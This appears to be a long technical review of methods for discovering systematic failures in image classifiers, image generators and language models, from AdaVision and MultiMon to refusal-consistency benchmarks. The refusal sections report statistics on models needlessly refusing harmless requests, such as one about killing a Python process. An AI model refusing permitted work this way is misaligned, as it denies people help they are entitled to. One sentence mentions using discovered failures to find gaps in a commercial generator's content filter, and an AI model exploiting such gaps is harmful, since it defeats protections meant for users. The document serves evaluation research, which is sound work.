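The test covered six ImageNet categories: bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. For each category, the researchers took the five AdaVision topics with the most failures from a single 20-minute session on ViT-H/14. One of the researchers ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles. Domino searched ImageNet's validation images and returned five slices per category. One variant of Domino described these slices with template phrases that BERT, a language model, completed. The other used captions that OFA, an image-captioning model, wrote for individual images in the slice.

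For each description, the researchers retrieved the closest images from LAION-5B and labeled the first 50 that fit. The model failed on an image if it predicted an object that was not in the picture. The researchers repeated the test on ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier, with the same AdaVision topics but new Domino slices.

| Average failure rate | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |
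| Domino, BERT captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, OFA captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Generic prompt, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation images | 11.5% | 23.7% |

The Domino figures include only usable captions. Across the two classifiers, 61.6% of the BERT captions and 33.3% of the OFA captions were nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", or did not mention the right object. One caption for a slice of lemon images described three oranges and an apple. Excluding these captions left about 10 BERT captions and 15 OFA captions for ViT-H/14, compared with AdaVision's 30 topics. The exclusion favors Domino, since a user would have to sort through the unusable captions.

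On ViT-H/14, Domino's topics had a lower failure rate than the ImageNet images but about six times the failure rate of the generic prompt. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that Domino's failure rates are close to the baselines therefore depends on which baseline one uses. The generic prompt is the more suitable one because it used the same image source, retrieval and definition of failure as the topics. The ImageNet figure rests on a looser definition, since many ImageNet photographs show several objects and a model that names an object other than the labeled one counts as wrong.

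The generic prompt is also an imperfect baseline, because CLIP tends to return clear, typical pictures for a plain phrase, and adding almost any detail might make the images harder. Captions with arbitrary details would have been a useful third baseline. The gap between Domino and the generic prompt is only six to seven percentage points on ViT-H/14, less than the ten-point minimum for an error slice in Domino's own benchmark. Domino found groups that were somewhat harder than usual, but on average they were not serious weaknesses.

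AdaVision also had an advantage because its users had searched the same collection that supplied the test images, but the advantage seems to have been small. When the researchers collected images of the same 30 topics through Google, ViT-H/14 still failed on about 23% of them. More importantly, several of the topics, including "lemon clipart", "toy banana" and "witch flying on a broom", are unlike the photographs that ImageNet mostly contains. The failures are real, but whether they matter depends on what the classifier is used for.

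### Why Domino did better in the user study

In Johnson and colleagues' user study, 73% of the hypotheses that people formed from Domino's slices were correct. That figure is a share of descriptions, whereas the 7% to 9% above is an average failure rate. Still, a hypothesis in that study counted as correct only if the accuracy gap was more than 20 points, about three times the average gap for Domino's captions on ViT-H/14.

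One likely reason is that ViT-H/14 made few errors. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per category, so a failure rate of 11.5% gives about six errors per category, from which Domino had to return five slices. At the default gamma of 10, its slices contained no errors, so Gao and colleagues raised gamma to 40. Values above 40 made the slices too incoherent. Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, trained a small network on only 15% of COCO and kept 75% for testing, which gave the methods many more errors to group.

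Jain and colleagues had the same problem with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their first model was 93% accurate and made too few mistakes for their purposes, so they trained a weaker one on a fifth of the data and analyzed that. This is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but someone who needs to know where a strong model fails can't substitute a weak one.

A shortage of errors is probably not the whole explanation. ResNet-50 made about twice as many errors on these categories, but Domino's captions still beat the generic prompt by only five to ten points. Even twelve errors per category is not many, though.

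The captions also differed, because people wrote the descriptions in Johnson and colleagues' study, and a person would not write "a photo of rowing on sandal". Even a sensible machine caption can describe a group of images without identifying what caused the errors. For example, OFA described one slice as a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched this description.

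The studies also used different image sources. Johnson and colleagues sampled from the photographs that Domino had searched, while AdaVision retrieved images from LAION-5B, which contains a much wider range of pictures. AdaVision's users could narrow or drop a topic after seeing how the model did on more images of it, whereas Domino does not revise its captions after such a test.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The two studies are still compatible, since Domino's slices can lead people to correct descriptions when a model makes many errors, while its automatic captions are a poor guide when a model makes few.

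### Repair as a test

If a description identifies a real weakness, training on images that match it should reduce the failures. Gao and colleagues trained ViT-H/14 further on 20 images from each of the 30 AdaVision topics, 600 in all. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 images retrieved with generic prompts.

| Accuracy on | Before | After generic images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
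| New LAION-5B images of the 30 topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Google images of the 30 topics | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other difficult topics, same categories | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

With only a small training set, accuracy on the topics rose by 18.6 points without falling on ImageNet, and the improvement carried over to images from Google. But generic images alone produced more than half of the gain, so a large part of the problem was that the model had seen too few web pictures of these objects, whatever the topic.

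The third row, which covers topics that the researchers did not train on, such as lace sandals and candles in mason jars, weakens the case further. On these topics, AdaVision images beat generic images by 9.1 points, about the same as their 8.7-point advantage on the training topics. If each description had isolated a separate weakness, the advantage should have been larger on the training topics. Difficult images of an object seem to help the model with that object in general. The repair shows that AdaVision finds useful training images, but the failure rates are better evidence of whether the descriptions are right.

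### When one repair makes another failure worse

A repair can also move the problem elsewhere. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studies models that rely on several shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in training but not in general. It introduces UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of city cars appear against a city background and 95% beside a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

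The researchers then measured how much accuracy fell when the background, the object or both were unusual. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever labeled group the model does worst on.

| Shortcuts labeled for training | Drop with unusual background | Drop with unusual object | Drop with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
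| Background only | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Object only | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Both | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

Fixing one shortcut more than doubled the accuracy drop from the other. Fixing one shortcut also worsened another in ImageNet, where nobody had planted them. Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and when Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on the test images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training that reduced a model's reliance on texture made it slightly more dependent on the watermark.

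The last column of the table is easy to overlook. The cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object were the hardest group, and every repair helped them. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how both things can be true, using a simplified linear model. Each cue has a strength, and the model adds up the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts those that point to the wrong one. Write $s_c$ for the strength of the real cue, here the shape of the car, and $s_j$ for the strength of shortcut $j$. The model is right about a group of images when

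$$s_c + \sum_{\text{helpful } j} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading } j} s_j > 0 ,$$

where the sums include only the shortcuts that nobody has removed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car's shape has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. For a city car on a city street beside a cow, the total is $2 + 3 - 2.5 = 2.5$, so the model is right. After training removes the background's influence, the total is $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, and the model is wrong because the background no longer offsets the cow. For a city car in a field beside a cow, the same training raises the total from $2 - 3 - 2.5 = -3.5$ to $-0.5$, which is still wrong but closer to right. In this simplified model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on others.

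Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the background's influence raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

It is unclear whether anything like this happened in the AdaVision repair. Gao and colleagues tested 19 control topics that the repair might have damaged, such as microwaves in kitchens, since a model that learns to recognize bananas on a countertop could stop recognizing the microwave behind them. Accuracy on these topics did not fall, but control topics only cover side effects that somebody has thought of. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point about the whole field, noting that a test for known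 shortcuts does not reveal whether a model has switched to an unknown one. Rerunning slice discovery after a repair is therefore worthwhile, in addition to retesting the old slices.

### Generating the new images

Image generators can supply pictures that even a collection of five billion lacks. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) uses one for the whole search. The system generates images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and records how often a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. A captioning model describes the misclassified images. The system then generates new images from each caption and compares their failure rate with that of the plain prompt. Finally, it shortens the caption to find the part that affects the failure rate.

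For flies, that part was "it is on a flower", which raised the failure rate from 0.48% to 4.11%. The classifier mistook 0.72% of these flies for bees, 497 times the rate for the plain prompt. It failed on 6.31% of crayfish in a net, compared with 0.93% of crayfish in general, and often mistook the netted crayfish for a chain-link fence.

The multiples are large mainly because the starting rates are so low. On real ImageNet photographs, the same classifier failed on 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish, so it did better on generated images of flies on flowers than on ordinary photographs of flies. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces typical, easy pictures. Failure rates on generated images are therefore meaningful only in comparison with rates on other generated images.

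They also checked the descriptions on real photographs, which is a stronger test. The classifier called none of the 30 images from a Google search for "fly" a bee, but it called two of the 30 from a search for "fly on flower" a bee. The number of crayfish images mistaken for a fence rose from zero to four when the search added a net. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the numbers are very small.

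Generators also have gaps and biases. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, although only about one in 10,000 real crayfish is. The search found a failure rate of 0.64% for Persian cats on a green background, but it missed Persian cats in snow, which had a rate of 8.15% when the researchers tried that prompt themselves. The plain prompt presumably produced few cats in snow, so the search had no such failures to describe.

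One way around this is to list the conditions in advance. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a set of attributes, such as color and background, and generates images for combinations of their values. It can limit the number of combinations by, for example, choosing them so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. *HiBug2* instead extends the slices it has already found, either by replacing one tag with a similar one or by asking a language model which other combinations are likely to fail. Both approaches can test groups that are absent from the test data, but only if someone has listed the relevant attribute.

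A generated image may also fail to match its prompt. Metzen and colleagues distinguish images that show the right object without the requested attribute, images of the wrong object, and images unlike anything in the real data. In the fly and crayfish study, the generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts. This exceeds the failure rates for the plain prompts, so some apparent classifier errors could be generator errors. Metzen and colleagues rank groups by median score rather than average so that a few bad images have little effect, but the median also hides a weakness that affects only a third of the group.

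Automatic checks help only partly. Alavi used an image editor to replace the backgrounds of photographs and a vision-language model to check the results. The edits rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the approved images had a different type of background. Testing a model on such images could therefore miss a weakness in the model.

Medical researchers especially need generated images because few real patients match on everything except one attribute. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) starts from a real scan and changes one attribute, such as the type of scanner, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. This gives a closer comparison than two separate groups of images, because it removes most of the differences between patients.

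Current generators can produce difficult images in large numbers. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) use a language model to add details to a caption, such as a blurred pond behind a dragonfly. They discard implausible captions, generate an image from each of the others, and use an object detector to confirm that the dragonfly is visible. The caption whose image is hardest for a ResNet-50 gains another detail in the next round. After three rounds, image classification accuracy falls by about 45%, including for models much stronger than the ResNet-50.

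This is evidence that strong models still have many failures to find, even when a standard test set contains few. The search generates one image per caption and builds on whichever proves hardest, so it does not measure how often the model fails on any particular description. A caption might be selected because ponds confuse the model or because that one image happened to be difficult. Telling these apart would require generating more images from the same caption and counting the easy ones too.

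## Failure mining with language models

Slice discovery usually starts from outputs already known to be wrong, which is a problem for language models because most prompts have no recorded correct answer. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) avoids the need for labels by comparing inputs in pairs. If two sentences describe different scenes and a model treats them as identical, it must be wrong about at least one of them, which the paper calls erroneous agreement. The paper's system, MultiMon, collects such pairs and uses a language model to name the kinds of failure behind them.

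### MultiMon's three stages

MultiMon looks for failures of CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators in 2023 used to encode their prompts. If CLIP gives two prompts nearly the same embedding, such as "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", a generator that depends on it will have difficulty producing different images for them.

In its first stage, MultiMon searches a large collection of sentences and measures the cosine similarity of every possible pair with both CLIP and DistilRoBERTa, a model trained only on text. It discards pairs whose DistilRoBERTa similarity is 0.7 or more, because they might mean the same thing, and ranks the rest by CLIP similarity. If the collection contains both shelf sentences, they will rank high if their CLIP similarity is very high and their DistilRoBERTa similarity is below 0.7. Tong and colleagues note that many pairs with different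 meanings score above this strict cutoff. A pair that shares nearly all its words could easily be one of them, but the search needs only some examples of each kind of failure.

The researchers searched 616,767 captions from COCO and 157,351 sentences from SNLI, a collection written for research on logical inference. They found about 2.1 million erroneous agreements in COCO and 34,000 in SNLI. The search doesn't generate any images, and generating one takes over a minute on some of the systems they tested.

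The second stage prompts a language model, such as GPT-4, with the 150 pairs that have the highest CLIP similarity. The model's task is to describe the general failures these pairs reveal, in enough detail that someone could produce more examples. From the shelf pair and others like it, GPT-4 can infer that the encoder may not distinguish quantifiers such as "few", "some" and "many".

The third stage tests that description on new sentences, much as the tests in the previous section used new images. GPT-4 uses the description to write 82 new pairs of sentences, such as "A bowl with many apples" and "A bowl with few apples". A pair counts as exposing the failure if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. For quantifiers, 98.7% of the new pairs exceeded that threshold.

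### What MultiMon found

Across the two collections, GPT-4 named 14 failures, Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named 8. GPT-4's list included negation, spatial relations and swapped roles, as in "A man teaching a woman" and "A woman teaching a man". Its 14 descriptions had an average success rate of 71%, ranging from 100% for negation to 1.2% for homonyms, words with more than one meaning. Homonyms sound like a plausible weakness, so without the third stage a reader would have had no reason to doubt that description.

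Similar embeddings don't always lead to a wrong image, so two of the researchers also labeled images from 100 MultiMon pairs and 100 baseline pairs, without knowing which were which. For each pair, one of four image generators generated an image from each sentence. The labelers decided whether each image matched the first sentence, the second or neither, and counted the pair as a failure if at least one image was wrong. 80% of the MultiMon pairs failed, compared with 20.5% of the baseline pairs.

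The baseline used the same steps but started from random pairs of captions. It shows that generators do not fail on just any pair that GPT-4 writes. However, its pairs could differ in several ways, such as "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall", whereas MultiMon's often differ in one detail. Some of the gap between MultiMon and the baseline may come from the size of these differences. Pairs with equally small differences that CLIP can tell apart would have been a better comparison.

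Many of the failures also appeared in generators with other text encoders. Tong and colleagues tried only 27 inputs. On DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, 70.8% produced wrong images, and on DALL-E 3, 69.3% did. All the inputs came from figures in the first version of their paper, and people tend to choose clear examples for figures, so a random sample might have transferred less often. The researchers also used MultiMon's failures to find gaps in a commercial image generator's content filter.

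### What the examples contribute

GPT-4 might have been repeating descriptions of CLIP's weaknesses from its training data. To check, Tong and colleagues prompted it for failures without showing it any scraped pairs. It produced only 2 of the 14 failures (homonyms and subtle differences in meaning), with an average success rate of 29.3%.

The number of failures GPT-4 named is more informative here than the success rate. Without the scraped pairs, its descriptions had an average success rate of 4.9% for homonyms and 53.7% for subtle differences. With the pairs, its descriptions of the same two failures averaged 44%, and the rate for homonyms was still low. The main benefit of the pairs was therefore the 12 failures that GPT-4 did not name without them.

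The examples also limit what MultiMon can find. It found the failure with past, present and future events only from the COCO captions, and the one with numbers only from SNLI. A user can ask the language model to write pairs about a subject that the collection lacks. When the researchers asked for pairs about Pokémon Go, a game newer than both collections, 66.9% succeeded. Such requests can extend known failures to a new subject, but they can't reveal a kind of failure that is absent from the scraped pairs.

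### The model that writes the tests

In MultiMon, GPT-4 describes a failure and writes the sentences that test it. To see how much the results depend on which model writes the sentences, Tong and colleagues gave some of GPT-4's descriptions to other language models. The table shows the success rates for four of them.

| GPT-4's description | Pairs by GPT-4 | Pairs by Claude | Pairs by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
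| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | 98.7% | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Past, present and future | 96.2% | 97.0% | 4.2% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 51.1% | 0.0% |

CLIP and the descriptions were the same in every column, so the differences come from the models that wrote the examples. GPT-3.5's examples alone would suggest that CLIP has no problem with quantifiers. Tong and colleagues suggest that better models follow the descriptions more faithfully, so MultiMon's success rates may be underestimates.

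The success rates could also be overestimates, because the instructions ask the writer for pairs that an encoder with this failure might confuse. A skilled writer will look for such pairs, so the success rate is a poor measure of how often CLIP confuses ordinary sentences about quantities. AdaVision and Domino avoided this problem in their new-image tests by choosing images only for how well they fit the description.

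The success rate also doesn't measure whether the two sentences mean different things. One of the 14 failures GPT-4 named was "near synonyms", with a success rate of 65.9%, but an encoder should place true synonyms close together. In the human study, labelers judged that about 9% of MultiMon's pairs described the same picture. When testing a language model, it would be sensible to have one model name the failures, another write the tests, and a person check a sample of the pairs.

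### When similar embeddings are not a failure

Erroneous agreement in an embedding may not carry over to the system that uses it. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested this with pairs of photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another. An earlier version of the paper, *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, gives the average cosine similarity of the paired photographs as more than 0.99. CLIP matched both photographs to the right captions in 1.9% of the pairs, when guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images using the same unmodified CLIP image network, got 93.2% of the pairs right.

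CLIP compares a single summary of each image with the caption, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 separate embeddings of image patches. When the researchers trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary, it scored 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version that received the patch embeddings. The network had kept the objects' positions, but the summary did not make them usable.

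The same could happen with text. A language model reads a prompt word by word and does not have to pass it through one summary embedding, so two prompts that an outside encoder places together may still get different responses. Tong and colleagues say that erroneous agreement should work for language models in principle, but it would require running the model and comparing its responses, or finding a substitute that takes less computation.

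### Agreement without labels

Safety testing often reduces a response to one of two outcomes: the model answers or it refuses. Write $f(x)$ for what the model does with request $x$ and $c(x)$ for what it should do. For a pair of requests $x$ and $x'$ that call for different treatment,

$$c(x) \ne c(x') \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = f(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{exactly one of the two outcomes is wrong.}$$

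Nobody has to know which one. If the model treats both requests alike in a share $a$ of the pairs, and gets both wrong in a share $b$ by answering the harmful request and refusing the harmless one, its error rate over all the requests is

$$\frac{a}{2} + b .$$

Suppose a model treats both requests alike in 30 of 100 pairs. It has made at least 30 errors on 200 requests, an error rate of at least 15%. The other 70 pairs look correct, but they include any pair in which the model got both requests wrong.

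*XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts for measuring unnecessary refusals, contains suitable pairs. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones, made by changing the safe prompts as little as possible. In one pair, the safe prompt is about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) and the unsafe one is about killing a person. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill". The unsafe prompts are needed to catch models that answer both and miss what the second request is about, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts.

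The signal works on this pair only because a person decided that the two requests need different treatment. MultiMon can automate that decision with DistilRoBERTa because two sentences with different meanings usually call for different pictures. But requests with different meanings often call for the same treatment. A model should help with both stopping a Python process and baking bread, and it should refuse two harmful requests even if their subjects are unrelated. If MultiMon's first stage looked for requests that differ in meaning but get the same treatment, it would mostly return pairs that the model handled correctly.

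For refusals, then, using the signal requires people to judge each pair instead of labeling each response. This still helps because the judgment does not depend on the model, so people can make it once and reuse the pairs on every new model. Judging a pair may also be easier than judging a single borderline request, because the edit draws attention to what makes one request harmful.

The choice of pairs strongly affects how many failures turn up. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The researchers excluded harmless requests with plainly protective wording, such as a question about preventing a crime, because models almost never refuse them. They asked for harmless requests that share sensitive words with their harmful counterparts, and models refused about 18% to 20% of those. As with MultiMon, these rates describe pairs designed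 to be difficult.

Pairs that were once difficult may also become easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the classic test suites for unnecessary refusals are now nearly saturated. Fixed lists of prompts are therefore unlikely to reveal many new failures, which is a reason to search for new pairs.

### One request in two wordings

Conversely, if a model answers only one of two requests that mean the same thing, one of the outcomes is wrong. If the requests are harmless, the mistake is the refusal.

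Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts. They took 2,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts from existing tests and generated five rewordings of each, for example by making the prompt more formal or by softening or hardening a keyword. They then ran several language models on the prompts and looked for refused prompts that had close neighbors among those the same model had answered.

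Such comparisons depend on the quality of the rewordings. ParaGuard accepts a rewording if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original, whereas MultiMon treats a similarity below 0.7 as evidence of different meanings. The two use different embedding models, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but 0.60 seems a loose standard for judging that two prompts make the same request. The collection also relies on automatic classifiers to select prompts that are harmless enough, and it keeps those with middling risk scores. If hardening a keyword turned a harmless request into a harmful one, a model would be right to treat the two differently.

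ParaGuard's main score is also ambiguous. It compares each refused prompt with the five most similar answered prompts, and is higher when the tested model processes their words more differently. A high score could therefore mean either that the model is inconsistent or that even the most similar answered prompts were not very close to the refused one. The share of groups of reworded prompts that contain both an answer and a refusal would be easier to interpret.

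The effect of wording varies between models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on requests prefaced with a mention of legal work. With two versions of a preface about being a lawyer, Llama refused 11 and 12 of 200 requests. Apertus refused 34 with the original version and 57 with the reworded one, so it refused at least 23 requests that it had answered with the original. Some of those changes could be random variation between runs. Llama may also have changed which requests it refused, since the 11 need not be among the 12. Comparing the responses request by request would show any such changes.

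### Tags before groups

MultiMon starts from examples of failures and then names them, as do methods that cluster errors and caption the clusters. Tag-first methods instead describe every input before looking for groups. *PRIME* (2023), an early example, searches for combinations of tags on which an image classifier does badly. It keeps a tag in a description only if removing the tag would leave a group on which the classifier does better. In an invented example, "fox, snow, night" would be shortened to "fox, snow" if the classifier did just as badly on foxes in snow by day.

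*HiBug2* automates more of the work. It shows a multimodal language model pairs of images and asks which attributes distinguish them. It also asks which attributes might make the task difficult. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole. Once the language model has tagged every image, the method tries combinations of tags, skipping any with fewer than ten images. The images that share a combination count as an error slice if the tested model's average score on them is at least 0.2 below its overall score.

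HiBug2 produces very long lists of error slices. On images of just five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 slices for a small classifier, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another image-text model. For the smallest of four models that locate people's joints, it found 11,357.

Many of these slices overlap, and some are probably due to chance. The small classifier was right on 78% of held-out test images. With that accuracy, it has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 20 points lower on a random group of ten images, so searching thousands of small groups would produce many false alarms. Tagging before searching makes the slices coherent but does not solve the multiple-testing problem that Chung and colleagues described for tabular data.

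The extra combinations that HiBug2 asks a language model to suggest were also difficult, although the language model had no information about the tested model. Average performance on them was 18.4% lower than overall for image classification, 27.2% lower for locating joints and 18.0% lower for detecting objects. General knowledge about a task can therefore help identify real weaknesses, though it probably works best for those that many models share. The amount of sharing varied, with the worst tenth of slices overlapping by 86% on average among four object detectors but by only 31% among the three classifiers.

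### GH-ESD: proposing and checking

*GH-ESD*, from December 2025, centers its method on these proposals. Object detection failures often involve relations between objects. GH-ESD uses full phrases such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", because the separate tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" do not specify that the person is in front of the bicycle.

The phrases come from two sources. A language model lists reasons a detector might fail, based on a short description of the task. Separately, a vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the images, and a language model turns recurring details into more hypotheses.

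A vision-language model then looks at each object or error and judges whether it fits a hypothesis. GH-ESD takes the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and converts them into a matching score between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} .$$

For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 give a matching score of 0.88. Correct detections also receive scores, so the method uses them as well as the errors.

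The last step checks whether errors become more common as the matching score rises. GH-ESD takes the cases with a score above 0.5, sorts them and slides a window along the list. It fits a straight line to the errors in each window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. In one example, this check confirmed that detectors mistake dumpsters for trucks. It rejected the hypothesis "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend.

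Keeping only the steepest slope makes the check fairly lenient. For example, if a window has five cases with scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector fails only on the last one, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. A stricter version, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation, did about equally well, with an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77 for the lenient version. But the benchmark leaves out most of the scattered mistakes that could fool the lenient version.

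Most of GH-ESD's success on that benchmark came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses drawn from that knowledge alone gave a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with 0.73 for the full method and 0.21 for hypotheses drawn from the images alone.

This seems to contradict MultiMon, where GPT-4 named only two failures when given no examples. GH-ESD used a much newer language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its failures were also easier to guess. People familiar with object detection would expect trouble with hidden or oddly shaped objects, and the benchmark's experts defined its slices from the pooled errors of several models, which favors common difficulties. It was harder to guess how CLIP confuses sentences. A language model's safety failures probably include both predictable and unexpected ones, so it would be sensible to use both general knowledge and examples from the model under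 test.

*GH-ESD* also repairs a detector by training it further on COCO's bicycle images, with more weight on the cases that were hardest for it. These included the group "bicycle partially occluded by a person." The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training. However, the weighted training used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the larger gain.

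### FailureAtlas: searching without a dataset

A method can test any hypothesis about an image generator by writing a prompt for it. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this systematically. It starts from 758 things to draw, such as "dog" or "screwdriver", and 437 attributes, such as colors, materials and actions. A language model rules out implausible combinations. The search tests each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two, which allows about 7.4 million combinations.

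For each combination, the generator draws 25 images. A vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about what each image shows, and the combination counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt. If the generator can't draw a dog, the search skips every other combination that includes one, such as a jumping dog. This saves time and keeps each description as short as possible. A small predictor, trained on the results so far, moves likely failures to the front of the queue, which roughly doubles how fast the search finds them.

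| Prompt contains | Stable Diffusion 1.5: tested | Error slices | SDXL Turbo: tested | Error slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thing | 758 | 21.3% | 758 | 12.0% |
| One thing, one attribute | 134,816 | 84.1% | 150,170 | 72.0% |
| One thing, two attributes | 303,893 | 44.0% | 889,487 | 37.3% |

In total, Chen and colleagues found 247,430 error slices for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo is the better model, but it passed more of the early tests, so the search tried more combinations and found more error slices. The share of failures falls in the last row because the search had already dropped the combinations that failed with one attribute.

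These are not error slices in the usual sense, because the 80% threshold is absolute and 84% of combinations fall below it, so most of them can't be unusually bad. The list shows what the generator can't do reliably. To decide what to fix first, a developer would have to rank the combinations by failure rate or by how often users ask for them.

The small number of images and the judge's errors both make the list of failures less certain. Suppose a generator draws a certain object correctly 85% of the time. With 25 images and a perfect judge, there is about a 16% chance that the object will score below 80% and appear on the list. Chen and colleagues found that the average success rate hardly changed after 25 images, but an average over 100,000 combinations can be stable while the individual results are noisy. Their judge agreed with people on 96% of the things drawn but only about 85% of the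 attributes. If the judge often misreads a particular attribute, a generator could draw that attribute perfectly and still fail. The same error would recur across hundreds of combinations and look like a coherent weakness in the generator.

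## Slice discovery tried on text

Most tests of slice discovery on text use classifiers, such as models that label news comments as toxic or product reviews as positive. The toxicity studies are the closest to language model safety. They mainly use one collection of about two million comments that readers posted on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Jigsaw, a research group within Google, sponsored the labeling. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), up to ten people rated most comments, and the dataset stores the share who called each one toxic.

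### Learning a slice from a few hundred labels

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, starts from the idea that a single error is often part of a wider pattern. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, it wrongly answered "Montreal". It also said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, although Paris is slightly further north. Both mistakes could come from treating cold places as northern ones. Given an error like the first, the proposed method finds others that may share its pattern, like the second, and a person confirms whether they do.

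The experiments used toxic comments, which the researchers embedded with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a comment belongs to a given slice. In each round, the program picked the comments the classifier was least certain about, looked up whether they belonged to the slice, and retrained the classifier. It used the dataset's own labels in place of a human annotator. This method needed fewer labels than picking comments at random to reach a given accuracy.

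The slice classifier learned identity slices such as "female" and "christian" accurately from a few hundred labels, but it hardly improved on "disagree" and "sad" in the first thousand. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists "disagree" and "sad" as whole-number fields, and Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus* explains that "sad" counts user reactions. These slices therefore seem to record how readers responded, which depends on the audience as well as the comment. Comments about women usually contain words that identify the topic, but no particular wording makes readers disagree.

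The researchers tried "disagree" with two kinds of input, Llama's embedding and the features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one comment.

| Input | Slice classifier | Best accuracy on "disagree" | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
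| Llama's embedding | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

An accuracy of 85.8% from 2% of the labels is hard to judge because the researchers do not report how common the slice is. Accuracy counts comments that the classifier correctly leaves out, so if 15% of the comments belonged to the slice, a rule that always answered "no" would score 85%. If the researchers used equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing would score 50%, and 85.8% would be a strong result. The number of available comments differed from slice to slice, which could mean that they balanced the data in some such way.

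The identity slices raise the same question. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how automatic labelers distort research on online conversations, found that 14% of comments in reply threads from this collection mention an identity group, so always answering "no" for "female" would be right at least 86% of the time on unfiltered comments like these. The table also shows the highest test scores from each setup, so its figures are probably a little high.

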